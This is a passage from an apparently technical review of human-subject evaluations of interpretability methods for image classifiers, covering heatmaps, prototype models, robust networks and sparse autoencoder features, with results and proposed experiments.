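Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for unaltered pictures in their usual proportions. On ImageNet, an automatic rule that accepted labels above a certain confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence reached 84.8%, and heatmaps raised this to as much as 88.8%. The heatmaps that ignore the classifier were among those with which people beat the automatic rule by 6 to 8 points, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from drawing attention to the object. On dogs, people did worse than the automatic rule whether or not they saw a heatmap.

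The researchers then compared human accuracy with three common scores for heatmaps. The first counts how often the brightest point falls inside a box that people drew around the object. The second is the IoU between the heatmap and that box. The third counts how often a box around the highlighted area has an IoU above 0.5 with the human-drawn box. All three correlated poorly with how accurately people judged the network's answers.

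One likely reason is that Nguyen and colleagues computed the scores only on pictures that the network had classified correctly, while participants had to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. If the network mistakes one breed of dog for another, a heatmap that covers the dog perfectly does not reveal the error. The same could be true of a unit that overlaps "dog" perfectly. This is an argument by analogy, since the experiment did not show participants any units, but it is a reason not to treat IoU as a stand-in for usefulness.

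### Models built to be interpretable

*HIVE* (2021) tested four explanation methods with nearly 1,000 people. One of them, GradCAM, uses heatmaps to explain an ordinary network after training. The other three make the explanation part of the prediction. ProtoPNet compares areas of a picture with examples it learned in training, called prototypes. ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree, and BagNet adds up evidence from small patches.

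The explanations made people trust the predictions, even incorrect ones. Explanations for correct and incorrect predictions were also too similar for people to tell which predictions were wrong. Building an explanation into a network therefore doesn't ensure that people can use it to catch mistakes, and it may do harm if a plausible reason makes them trust a wrong answer more.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises how the study treated prototypes. People rated several qualities on fine scales, which gives unreliable results for vague ideas such as similarity. They also saw the prototypes grouped by class and without activation values, which is not how many of these models classify a picture. Without those values, people couldn't tell how strongly each prototype matched, which is part of the evidence the model used.

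That objection is partly convincing, although the researchers who raised it were proposing their own test. It applies most to ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, and gives no reason to doubt the GradCAM result. Hiding the activation values makes the explanation less complete, but the critics would still need to show that people catch more errors when they can see those values.

Correcting a network is harder still, because a person must notice the error, find its source and make a change that fixes it. In the corrections to concept bottleneck models described earlier, Koh and colleagues simulated the person by inserting the right labels, so they didn't test whether people can do this. To test whether concept scores help people debug a model, researchers could give one group the X-ray and the model's concept scores, let them change any scores they think are wrong, and compare the final accuracy with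 that of a group who see only the X-ray and the model's answer.

### The same task for regularized and ordinary networks

The most relevant experiment would give people the same task on a regularized network and an ordinary one. Two comparisons described earlier favour training for interpretability. Blinded raters found more readable units in language models with SoLU, and crowdworkers rated the units of label-free bottlenecks slightly higher than named units in an ordinary network. Both comparisons used the easiest kind of task, judging whether a unit's strongest activations share a theme or fit a name.

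The nine-network experiment included a ResNet-50 trained to resist small changes to a picture that fool ordinary networks. This training acts as a regularizer, though its purpose is robustness, not interpretability. With synthetic references, people predicted the robust network's units significantly better than those of the ordinary ResNet-50. They also predicted them better than the units of every other network tested with such references except GoogLeNet.

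Zimmermann and colleagues found no practically relevant difference between any of the networks when the references were photographs. The gain may therefore come from better pictures of the units rather than clearer units. In an ordinary network, the program that makes synthetic pictures can increase a unit's activation with patterns that look like noise to people. A robust network responds less to such patterns, so the program has to produce something more recognisable. This helps people who rely on synthetic pictures, but photographs were still far more helpful for both networks.

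Zimmermann and colleagues compared SAE features with the original units, using the MIS in place of people. In one layer of GoogLeNet, the original units already averaged 0.912, and SAE features scored about the same. In a less interpretable layer of a ResNet-50, the average rose from 0.854 for the original units to as much as 0.922 for SAEs with ten times as many units.

| Layer of the ResNet-50 | Average number of active units | MIS |
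|---|---|---|
| SAE, weakest sparsity penalty | 233 | 0.892 |
| SAE, moderate penalty | 99 | 0.916 |
| SAE, best score | 41 | 0.922 |
| SAE, strongest penalty | 35 | 0.918 |

The weakest penalty already produced more than half of the improvement over the original units. Cutting the number of active features from 99 to 41 added only 0.006 to the score. Beyond a certain point, then, extra sparsity seems to raise this score very little, which fits the finding that sparsely active units are not reliably easier for people. Training an SAE on the activations of a randomised ResNet-50 would show how much of the gain depends on what the network learned.

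Doing the experiment with people is not especially expensive. The nine-network study used 84 units per network and 30 answers per unit. If each participant answers 40 questions, that takes 63 participants per network. At the study's rate of $2.79 per person, comparing two networks would cost about $350, plus fees and payments for responses that fail the quality checks.

But some details of the task would need to change. Zimmermann and colleagues leave out units with constant activation when they compute the MIS. Such units are rare in most ordinary networks, but a regularizer could produce many of them, so a fair comparison would need to include the number of units left out.

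The harder version of the task also works poorly for sparse units. If a unit outputs zero for 99% of pictures, its 95th percentile is zero, the same as its minimum, so a question that compares pictures from those two points has no right answer. Choosing pictures by their activation as a share of the unit's maximum would avoid such ties and test whether people can predict a sparse unit's weaker responses as well as its strongest ones.
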